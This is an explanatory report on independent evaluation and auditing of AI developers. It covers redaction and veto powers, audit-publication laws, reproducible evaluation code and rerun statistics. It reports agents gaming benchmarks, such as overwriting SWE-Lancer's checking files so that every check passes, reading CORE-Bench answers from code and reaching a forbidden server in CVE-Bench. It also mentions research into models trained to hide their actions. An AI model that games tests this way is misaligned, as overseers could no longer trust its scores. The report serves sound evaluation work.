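In much of the public argument, people don't distinguish between four powers a company may have over an evaluator's report. The company may be able to comment on a draft, remove confidential facts from it, approve or block the whole text, or choose who writes it. An evaluator can truthfully claim editorial control even when the company has three of these powers.

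A company that can only comment may point out mistakes, but the evaluator decides what to do about them. OpenAI wants to read reports early to check their accuracy and have time to fix faults, and both reasons are sound. Outsiders who have spent six weeks in a company will misunderstand some of what they saw, and a report that describes a way around a safeguard before the company has closed it could help attackers. Readers lose little as long as the waiting period is limited and the evaluator reports any substantial changes. Comments can still weaken a report if, as in the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators worry about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders.

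The power to remove confidential facts is easier to justify but does more damage. Both companies want to protect trade secrets, and Reuters notes that they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

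The overlap between supporting evidence and commercially sensitive information is likely to be large in Apollo's first report, which concerns the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control. If Apollo found that training had rewarded a model for hiding its actions, the best evidence would be the reward, the training data, and a record of how the behaviour changed. A competitor could use the same material to learn how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI could therefore remove it for a legitimate reason, and readers could not examine the evidence for a serious conclusion.

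Apollo's agreement does not let OpenAI request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. This rule would stop a company from removing an embarrassing fact with no commercial value. It would not help much when a fact is both embarrassing and secret, because the company can cite secrecy instead. Apollo's right to explain the effect of each redaction is more useful in such cases, because readers then know which conclusions they have to take on trust and can give them less weight than conclusions with published evidence.

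Approval goes further, because it lets a company block a report that is accurate and contains no secrets. Anthropic keeps this power over new firms on the grounds that those firms are still learning how its models work. Their inexperience is a good reason for Anthropic to check a draft and explain what the evaluators have misunderstood, but a weak reason for a veto, since Anthropic could publish a reply to a report it considered wrong. Approval also lowers the value of favourable reports, even if the company has never blocked a report, because readers cannot tell what is missing, as with the silent exit from METR's pilot. If Anthropic wants to keep the veto for a firm's first project, it could let the firm announce the project in advance and say publicly if Anthropic blocks the result.

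Experts told Reuters they were concerned about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. A company has good reasons to be selective, since it is giving outsiders access to valuable secrets and few organisations have the necessary skills. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who will work on site, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a company that expects a harsh report from one evaluator can choose a milder evaluator instead, and that choice biases the result even if the report is honest, complete and free of redactions.

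Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but other financial ties can also create conflicts of interest. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays the firm, though according to The Next Web, it said when announcing the arrangement that this was not how it should work. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information cited by Mowshowitz, but Goodfire turned the offer down. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and office space.

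Evaluators that refuse payment still depend on developers for access. The proposed ban on working at two developers at once could make this dependence worse if it applied to whole organisations. An evaluator limited to one company at a time would lose all its current embedded work if that company ended the contract, and it could not compare different companies' safeguards. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so no such general ban seems to be in force. Applying the ban only to individual staff would protect secrets while restricting evaluators much less.

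The four powers also differ in how easily a reader can detect their use. An evaluator can report the comments it received and mark the facts a company removed. Readers can't detect a blocked report unless somebody announced the work beforehand, which is one benefit of OpenAI's November announcement. Apollo has publicly committed to two reports on four named claims, so readers will notice if a report never appears or omits a claim. Readers have no similar way to check the choice of evaluator, since companies don't usually say whom they rejected.

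### The White House Accord

The next agreements will follow partly from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

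The commitment may require little publication. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which doesn't specify what they may publish or whether they must carry out an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If so, a company may be able to satisfy the Accord with an assessment whose results on internal models remain private.

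The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which are due by January 31, 2027. Companies will therefore choose their auditors, and perhaps negotiate the contracts, before the auditors know what minimum standards to check. Some experts warned Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies building the most powerful models could dictate how outsiders examine them.

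Evaluators have started to write standards for their own working conditions. Transluce will document the terms of its pilot using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. Companies could adopt such a standard in their audit contracts and state which of the four powers they keep. Readers could then compare the auditors' freedom across the six companies before any reports come out, though not the auditors' competence.

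## Audit results that the law requires to be published: New York City, the European Union and US states

A law can require a company to publish audit results rather than leave that decision to the company's contract with its auditor. New York City has done this for hiring software, and the European Union has done it for very large online platforms. Neither law targets frontier AI, but both have been in force long enough for researchers to study the published results. Several US states have since passed laws on frontier AI developers, but only one of those laws requires an audit.

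### What New York City makes employers post

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* in November 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to screen people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website before using the tool and keep the summary there for at least six months after last using the tool.

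The most important figure in the summary is the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor divides each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moved forward, by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80.

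US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's *AEDT FAQ* confirms that the law does not require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The summary must also give the number of applicants in each group, which helps readers judge whether chance could explain a gap between groups. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap of ten percentage points is only about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. With 10,000 of each, the same gap would be about 14 standard errors, too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

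Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, which may not reflect how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which means the two groups' rates are equal. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview, but the posted summary would not show this.

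The summary also leaves applicants who did not state their sex or race out of the ratios, though it gives their number. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these applicants could shift a group's selection rate. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and all *x* applicants of unknown group belonged to it, the group's true selection rate would lie between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*), depending on how many of them the tool selected. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, 20 unknown applicants could put the women's rate anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120, and their impact ratio between 0.67 and 1.00.

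Of the audits the researchers studied, 83 per cent lacked such information for some applicants. Where they could calculate the range, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which is unlikely because it assumes that the unknown applicants all belong to one group. The figure fell to 28 per cent when the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

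The law requires only a summary, so the full audit can stay private. The audit need not cover age or disability. It can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and applicants often cannot tell how much of it came from the employer they are applying to. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. In 62 per cent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool was for. This matters because a pooled average can hide a bias that affects only some jobs. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study in which tools that could pass a bias audit still discriminated by race and role.

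### Which employers published

In late 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices telling applicants about a tool. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a dedicated applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted a report.

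The other 95 per cent were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it did not. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a report is missing and an outsider cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it.

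The published results looked remarkably good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers had withheld bad results, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Employers also have a financial reason not to publish, since the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a bad published ratio could be used against them in a discrimination case that would cost much more.

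Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 44 reports they could find up to November 2024, covering 116 audits. They found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This figure is a share of audits, whereas the earlier study's 9 in 386 is a share of individual ratios. The sample audit in the city's rule contains 23 ratios. If each had an independent 9 in 386 chance of falling below 0.8, about 42 per cent of such audits would contain at least one ratio below that level. The two findings are therefore closer than they look, although real ratios are not independent and the second sample was larger.

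Their search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection of reports. Employers or auditors sometimes posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results were lost to anyone who hadn't saved a copy. Some reports were also very poor. The rule allows made-up test data when there are too few real applicants. In some audits, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, so the audit would tend to find no bias whatever the tool does.

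In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and judged the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. In addition, 75 per cent of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached DCWP.

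Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add an important detail about those 32 companies: they came from lists that Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. All of them had therefore already posted an audit, and the review could not have caught an employer that had posted nothing. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and conducted a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.)

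Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner who has a larger budget and considers algorithmic decisions one of the agency's priorities.

### How platform audits reach the public in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act is much clearer about who has to publish. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the European Commission designates by name. Every year, each service must hire an independent organisation to audit its compliance with the Act. These are audits in the strict sense because they check each service against a standard set by law.

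*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the Act's list of what the auditor's report must contain, which includes the elements audited, the method, the main findings, and an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) adds that the auditor must recommend specific measures wherever an opinion is not positive. The company then has a month to adopt its own report explaining how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't.

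Article 42 of the Act requires the company to send the results to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is established, and to publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. The company may remove confidential information from the public version, as well as anything that could create serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. If it does, it must send the Commission and the national regulator the complete report and its reasons for the removals.

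An official can therefore compare the two versions. The UK parliamentary committee that asked for METR's unredacted assessment of Anthropic has so far been unable to do this. Article 42 requires the company to give its reasons for removing passages to the regulators, but not to the public. It also does not require the auditor to state whether the missing passages mattered to the conclusions, as METR does in its redaction summaries.

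The published reports are long and include details that frontier AI assessments usually omit. BDO's *2025 X DSA Audit Report* (2025) lists the auditor's tests and results over about sixty pages, and its appendices cover the sampling method and the written agreement between X and BDO. METR's reviews at most describe the terms of such agreements. The audits are also broad. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* reports that auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations in the first round.

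### Why the same opinion can mean different things

Platforms cannot be reliably compared by their audit opinions, because the auditors did not all apply the same test. In *DSA Audits*, the DSA Observatory compared how the reports on eight platforms covered the obligation to let users declare that a post is commercial. All eight platforms passed, but the auditors seemed to understand the obligation differently and varied in how rigorously they checked it, so a platform that passed might not have passed under another platform's auditor.

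*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of four first-round reports on social media platforms, likewise found inconsistent methods and large differences in technical depth. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the data that platforms publish about themselves. This weakness is serious because checking that data is one of the main reasons to have an outside auditor.

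Redaction makes it harder to judge how thorough an audit was. *Beyond the Checkbox* relied on the non-confidential versions of the reports, as any outsider must. A report that looks shallow may describe a superficial audit or a thorough one whose details the company removed. Sometimes the redaction is obvious, as in a Pinterest report listed by *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), which has a file name ending in "with-Redactions".

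The platforms also choose and pay their auditors. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that KPMG, Deloitte and EY did nearly all the first audits, and that many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms. One exception was X, which hired FTI Consulting. FTI gave X negative opinions in areas that the Commission was investigating, including the management of systemic risks. This broke with a norm that the larger firms were trying to establish.

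By the second round, X had switched to BDO. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes that of the 19 services that had published two rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X may have had other reasons to switch, and one case proves little about whether critical auditors lose business. Readers know about the switch only because both reports are public and name the auditor.

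### Whether anyone could use the results

The argument for requiring publication is that applicants, customers, researchers and regulators will act on what they read. In New York, applicants mostly couldn't, because trained students rarely found a report within half an hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help a person decide whether to apply. The reports were much more useful to researchers. Gerchick and colleagues combined the scattered tables into an open dataset, and because the law requires the impact ratio and applicant counts, they could calculate what the missing data might hide.

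The Comptroller's audit also shows that the published documents were good enough to reveal potential violations. DCWP had the same documents but did not use its own formal review procedure or consult the city's technical experts.

In the EU, every designated service has an audit report that names its auditor, so a missing report would stand out. But the Act leaves the choice of method largely to the auditors. New York's law, by contrast, specifies the calculation but lets employers decide whether they are covered. Neither law settles both who is covered and how they are tested, and a duty to publish can produce usable information if the law does so.

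Even then, publication can have perverse effects. Some employers in New York gave up automated tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That could be good or bad, depending on whether the recruiters who took over were less biased than the software, and no law requires employers to audit recruiters. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices to applicants and employees but no bias audit, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts may still consider evidence that an employer tested for bias, so an employer can benefit from testing without having to publish the result.

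### Frontier AI laws and the EU Code of Practice

Most of the rules for frontier developers concern what the developer writes about itself. The table sets them beside the two older laws.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Outside audit or evaluation | What goes only to the regulator | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, New York City | In force since July 2023 | Yearly bias audit | Nothing routinely | A summary on the employer's website |
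| Digital Services Act, EU | In force; first audit reports in late 2024 | Yearly audit of compliance | Passages the company removed, with its reasons | The rest of the report |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Not required | Incident reports; summaries of the risks from models used internally | A safety framework; a transparency report on each new model |
| RAISE Act, New York State | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required | Incident reports | A safety framework |
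| SB 315, Illinois | Signed in 2026 | Yearly independent audit | Depends on the law's access and retention rules | Audit results, as its publication rules provide; a safety framework; transparency reports |
| Code of Practice, EU | Voluntary; in use since August 2025 | Access for independent evaluators | The unredacted safety framework and model report | Summaries, in some cases |

California's SB 1047 would have required yearly audits by independent assessors, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the bill's successor, SB 53, as narrower, with penalties of at most $1 million per violation. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The developer must also state in its transparency reports how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting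 that none were.

SB 53's redaction rules are better for readers than those in the EU's platform law. A developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But the published document must describe what kind of information was removed and why, as far as possible without giving the information away, and the developer must keep the original for five years. These rules cover only the developer's own documents, and SB 53 does not require anyone to publish an evaluator's separate report.

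Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that the law has no robust requirement for third-party verification. The most detailed study of how the law is being put into practice is more favourable. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they claim. (One of the authors works at Transluce, and another has since joined Anthropic.)

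More than a year after California's law passed, checking companies' frameworks is less developed than publishing them. Singer and colleagues write that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat some basic choices as still open, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be. If a framework can be vague, an outside evaluator will struggle to show that a company broke it, and publishing the framework will not help much. Singer and colleagues still consider the law a critical first step because it generates evidence for later policies.

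New York State's RAISE Act follows California's approach, while Illinois goes further by requiring audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from October 2026, names Illinois, California and Virginia as the states that did so that year, but of the three, only Illinois requires developers to undergo audits. Its law, SB 315, requires an audit every year and sets rules on access, retention and publication. Unlike the White House Accord, it binds developers whether or not they sign up.

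The Illinois law should avoid New York City's worst problem because there are few frontier developers and most are well known. But it could easily repeat the EU's problem unless somebody sets common methods. California may supply some of what is missing. Its SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The registry could keep out incompetent firms, but it could also lead evaluators to avoid calling their work audits, as METR already does. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license auditors.

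The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories give the EU's AI Office their complete safety framework and a report on each model that covers any external evaluations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they publish only high-level summaries, and only when these are needed to reduce risks. They can skip the summaries for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as an existing one. Developers therefore have considerable discretion over whether to publish anything.

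The Code has stronger provisions on what evaluators may publish themselves. Signatories promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including ones with minimal safety restrictions, and to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and disclose responsibly, and to let them publish within 30 business days unless a serious risk justifies a longer delay.

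These promises are part of the Code's rules on monitoring models after release, so they would not help an evaluator who wants to write about a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission's powers to demand information and access were due to begin on August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

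## Open evaluation code: what others can rerun and what they still cannot check

New York City's rule specifies which ratio auditors must calculate, so anyone with the applicant counts can recalculate it. Tests of AI models have no such standard calculation, so an outsider needs the evaluation code to repeat one. Some evaluators publish theirs. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free framework for writing and running tests, and a public collection called Inspect Evals now has more than 120 tests that run on it. According to *inspect evals*, Arcadia Impact's funding appeal for the collection, users include the UK institute, METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's AI testing centre.

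### The parts of one test

The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, uses a short example based on the Sally-Anne test from psychology, which assesses whether a person can identify someone else's false belief.

The *dataset* lists questions with their correct answers. In one question, Hannah and Noah enter a patio where a sweater lies in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The correct answer is the pantry. Without the dataset, another researcher would have to write new questions, and could not tell whether a different score came from the model or from the new questions. Researchers also need to know which version was used, because a dataset can change while keeping its name, as ProtocolQA did.

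The *prompt* is the question plus any instructions around it, such as the instruction in the example to reason step by step. If the original wording is missing, a rerun on the same questions can produce a very different score. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites the case of LLaMA-65B, which scored 63.7 on a large multiple-choice exam under one research group's code and 48.8 under another's. The two programs used different prompts and extracted the answer from the model's text in different ways.

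Inspect calls the program that lets the model act the *solver*. Here it has the model reason, answer, and then criticise its own answer. For an agent, the solver also supplies tools such as a web browser and keeps the model working until it finishes or runs out of time. Someone who has to rebuild the solver will probably build one that performs better or worse than the original. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with a general-purpose agent program and with one designed for the test. On software repair tasks, the specialised program did better in 11 of 12 comparisons.

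The *scorer* compares the answer with the target. Models tend to answer this kind of question at length, so the example uses a language model as the grader. The code does not name that model, so anyone repeating the test would have to find out which one graded the original run. A different grader may accept answers that the first one rejected. Masters and colleagues measured this effect by regrading stored outputs without rerunning any model. The pass rate on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, was 34.2 or 13.3 per cent, depending on the definition of a pass. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher, depending on the grader.

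The *log* records each input to the model, the model's output and how the scorer graded it. By default, Inspect saves the log in a folder on the computer of the person who runs the test, so it becomes public only if that person uploads it. Suppose the original report gives a score of 60 per cent and a rerun gives 52. A researcher with both logs can find the questions that account for the gap and see whether the model answered differently or the scorer graded differently. They could do little more than guess at the cause from the code alone.

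A log of a model's outputs can also let others recompute its scores without running the model. For *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), a test on German constitutional court rulings, the researchers stored 64 sets of model predictions. They gave an AI agent these predictions, the correct answers, the grading model's recorded decisions and a written description of the scoring, but withheld their own scoring code and results. The agent wrote a new scoring program and reproduced the published scores. This confirms the arithmetic, and the check can be repeated even when the models are no longer available.

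### From a collection to a register

Somebody has to check that the public copy of a test matches the original. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how contributors to Inspect Evals did this. They ran leading models on part of the test and compared the results with the published ones. A deviation of more than 5 per cent called for an investigation. Such deviations were fairly common because authors had not published details such as the exact model version or the temperature, a setting that controls randomness.

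As the Inspect Evals collection grew, its maintainers could no longer keep everything working in one package. *About the Register* explains that a test should give the same results years later, which is easiest if the supporting software never changes. But different tests need different versions of that software, so fixing the version for each test causes conflicts when somebody installs them together.

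Since May 8, 2026, authors have had to keep the code for new tests in their own public repositories, and Inspect Evals lists the tests without hosting them. Each listing points to one exact version of the code, so everyone who follows it runs the same program. Before Inspect Evals accepts a listing, automated checks confirm that this version exists. According to the Inspect Evals user guide, Anthropic's Claude then reviews whether the code defines a test with a dataset and a scorer, matches its description and contains nothing malicious. The maintainers' standards on validity and scoring were once required for acceptance but are now advice.

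A listing shows readers which code to run, but not whether the test is any good. It also depends on the author's repository, so if that is deleted or goes offline, only people who kept a copy can run the test.

The older tests remain in the package, which the London non-profit Generality Labs now maintains. Only pre-approved contributors may change the code, according to the November release notes (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, 2026). Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. The maintainers recommend about 100 gigabytes of free disk space, and a few tests need 32 gigabytes of memory, so most of the collection will run on an ordinary computer, though the models being tested usually will not.

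### What the code does not supply

A faithful rerun requires the same model, and a model's name does not guarantee this. One example command in Inspect's documentation specifies "claude-3-5-sonnet-latest", a label that can refer to different versions at different times. The newer instructions for Inspect Evals use a safer name that includes a release date. Even then, the unannounced changes that Brundage and colleagues warn about can spoil a rerun. Kapoor and colleagues encountered several such changes, including at OpenRouter. It forwards requests to many providers and could by default supply versions compressed to different degrees.

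The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to try a few questions first and check whether the results roughly agree with published scores. This would catch a badly degraded model but probably not a slightly degraded one.

Outsiders cannot rerun tests on a model once the company retires it, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But if a model's weights are downloadable, as with gpt-oss-120b, anyone who keeps the files can repeat a test indefinitely.

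Private access also makes results hard to check. Outside evaluators often test an early version of a model, or one without its usual safeguards, while the public can only use the finished product. If someone else runs the evaluator's code on the product and gets a lower score, they cannot tell from the code whether the evaluator made a mistake, the developer changed the model, or the developer switched on a filter.

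Authors also leave out much that they could easily publish. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scores twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their tests. The four papers on older question-and-answer tests averaged 0.66, and the eight on agents averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none fully specified a fixed copy of the test environment. The sample is small, but leaving the environment underspecified is a serious omission for agents because they work inside it. For agents that operate a computer, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that scores are comparable only if authors fix and disclose the operating system, the application versions and the agent software.

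Rerunning evaluations can also be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine tests. The cheapest test cost $13 per evaluation on average and the most expensive over $450. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the most expensive test because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Volunteers for Inspect Evals often checked a new test on only 10 to 20 per cent of its questions, or spent at most $100.

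### How much two runs should differ

Suppose a test has 200 tasks. A model always solves 100 of them, never solves 60, and solves the remaining 40 half the time. On average it solves 100 + 20 = 120 tasks, a score of 60 per cent.

When somebody reruns the same 200 tasks, only the 40 that the model solves half the time can change the score. Each of these has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the number of solved tasks has a variance of 40 × 0.25 = 10 and a standard error of √10, or about 3.2 tasks (1.6 percentage points). The difference between two runs has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.24 points, so the two scores should be within 1.96 × 2.24, or about 4.4 points, of each other 95 per cent of the time. Chance can therefore explain a gap of three points, but a gap of eight suggests that the model, the settings or the code has changed.

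A reader who knows only the total score cannot work out how much it varies by chance between runs. The usual formula, √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), gives a standard error of 3.5 points because it treats every task as if the model had a 60 per cent chance of solving it. The reader would then accept a gap of up to 9.6 points between two runs as chance and overlook a real change. A better estimate requires the results for each task over several runs, which are in the logs.

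The 3.5 points are the standard error for how well the model does on tasks of this kind, which people usually want to know, rather than on these particular 200. Another 200 tasks might happen to include more easy ones or more impossible ones. If the 200 are a random sample of all such tasks, the score is uncertain by 1.96 × 3.5, or about 6.8 points either way.

Reruns hardly reduce this uncertainty. Of the variance of 0.24 per task, 0.05 comes from the model's inconsistency and 0.19 from differences between tasks. Reruns reduce only the first part, so ten runs would lower the uncertainty from 6.8 to 6.1 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 6.0 without new tasks. Abbas and colleagues use a similar split, taken from the statistician Evan Miller's work at Anthropic, to decide how often to repeat a test. They stop when the variance from inconsistency, divided by the number of runs,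 is much smaller than the variance between tasks.

New tasks can also reveal mistakes that a rerun repeats. Suppose a team accidentally left the answers to 20 of its test's 200 tasks where the model could find them, and the model would otherwise have failed all 20. Its real score is 50 per cent, but every rerun will give about 60. A second team that wrote 200 new tasks without the leak would get about 50. Chance alone could produce a gap of up to 9.7 points between two such sets of tasks, so the second team would have only about an even chance of noticing that something was wrong. Rerunning the original test could not reveal the leak at all, so reproducing a score is weaker evidence than replicating it with new tasks, however closely the scores agree.

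The same noise makes the 5 per cent check at Inspect Evals less informative than it sounds. If a volunteer ran a correct copy of this test on 40 of the 200 tasks, the score would differ from the published one by more than five points about four times in ten. Some of the deviations that maintainers investigated probably arose by chance from the choice of questions.

### Faults that openness exposed

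The most systematic check of open tests is by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They studied 17 widely used tests of AI agents, along with published reports of errors, and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether an agent can pass a task only by having the skill being tested, and whether the scorer passes an agent only if it completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten open tests and ran experiments to confirm the faults they suspected. Seven of the ten had faults in the tasks, and seven had faults in the scoring. Eight were published with no acknowledgement of their weaknesses.

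Other researchers started from transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues used AI models to search the records of their own runs for shortcuts and errors, and published all the logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the airline tasks in τ-bench with 13 models. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, generated most of their transcripts by rerunning public tests in Inspect Evals. They used AI scanners to search for four kinds of fault, and people graded 742 of the transcripts to check the scanners' results.

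| Test | Fault | Effect | How the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | An agent that gives empty answers scores 38 per cent | Reading the tasks and scorer, then a run (Zhu and colleagues) |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files that check their work | A score of 100 per cent is possible without solving anything | Reading the code and test setup (Zhu and colleagues) |
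| KernelBench | The scorer tries too few kinds of input | Scores 31 points too high | Reading the scorer, then re-examining earlier solutions (Zhu and colleagues) |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the test came out | 13 of 46 tasks broken; one agent's score 28 points too low | Running the test later (Zhu and colleagues) |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | The official example agent contained real test questions | The researchers discarded that agent's results | Reading transcripts (Kapoor and colleagues) |
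| τ-bench, airline tasks | Errors or ambiguities in 25 of 50 tasks | Average score 20.8 per cent instead of 40.0 | Reading transcripts, then checking by hand (Kirgis and colleagues) |
| CORE-Bench | Answers appear in files the agent receives | Not measured | Rerunning the test, then reading transcripts (Mohl and colleagues) |

The code was enough to reveal faults in two tests. In τ-bench, some customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The scorer only checks that the booking has not changed, so an agent that never replies also passes. Such an agent scored 38 per cent, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. SWE-Lancer kept its checking files in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the contents without the password. It could replace each check with a line asserting that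 1 equals 1, which always passes.

Transcripts showed more clearly what agents did. One CORE-Bench task told the agent to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the resulting graph. GPT-5.4 found the labels in the third program's code and submitted them. The answer was correct, so the scorer accepted it. Other agents gave correct answers and failed, for instance by calling a line "light blue" when the expected answer was "blue".

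Running a test was the natural way to find faults that depend on the outside world or on how parts of the system interact. Nobody could have predicted from OSWorld's code alone which websites would later change their layout. Zhu and colleagues also ran trials of CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skills, and noticed that agents always passed one type of attack. The agents could directly reach a server that was meant to be off limits, and success rates fell by 10 per cent once the researchers blocked this access.

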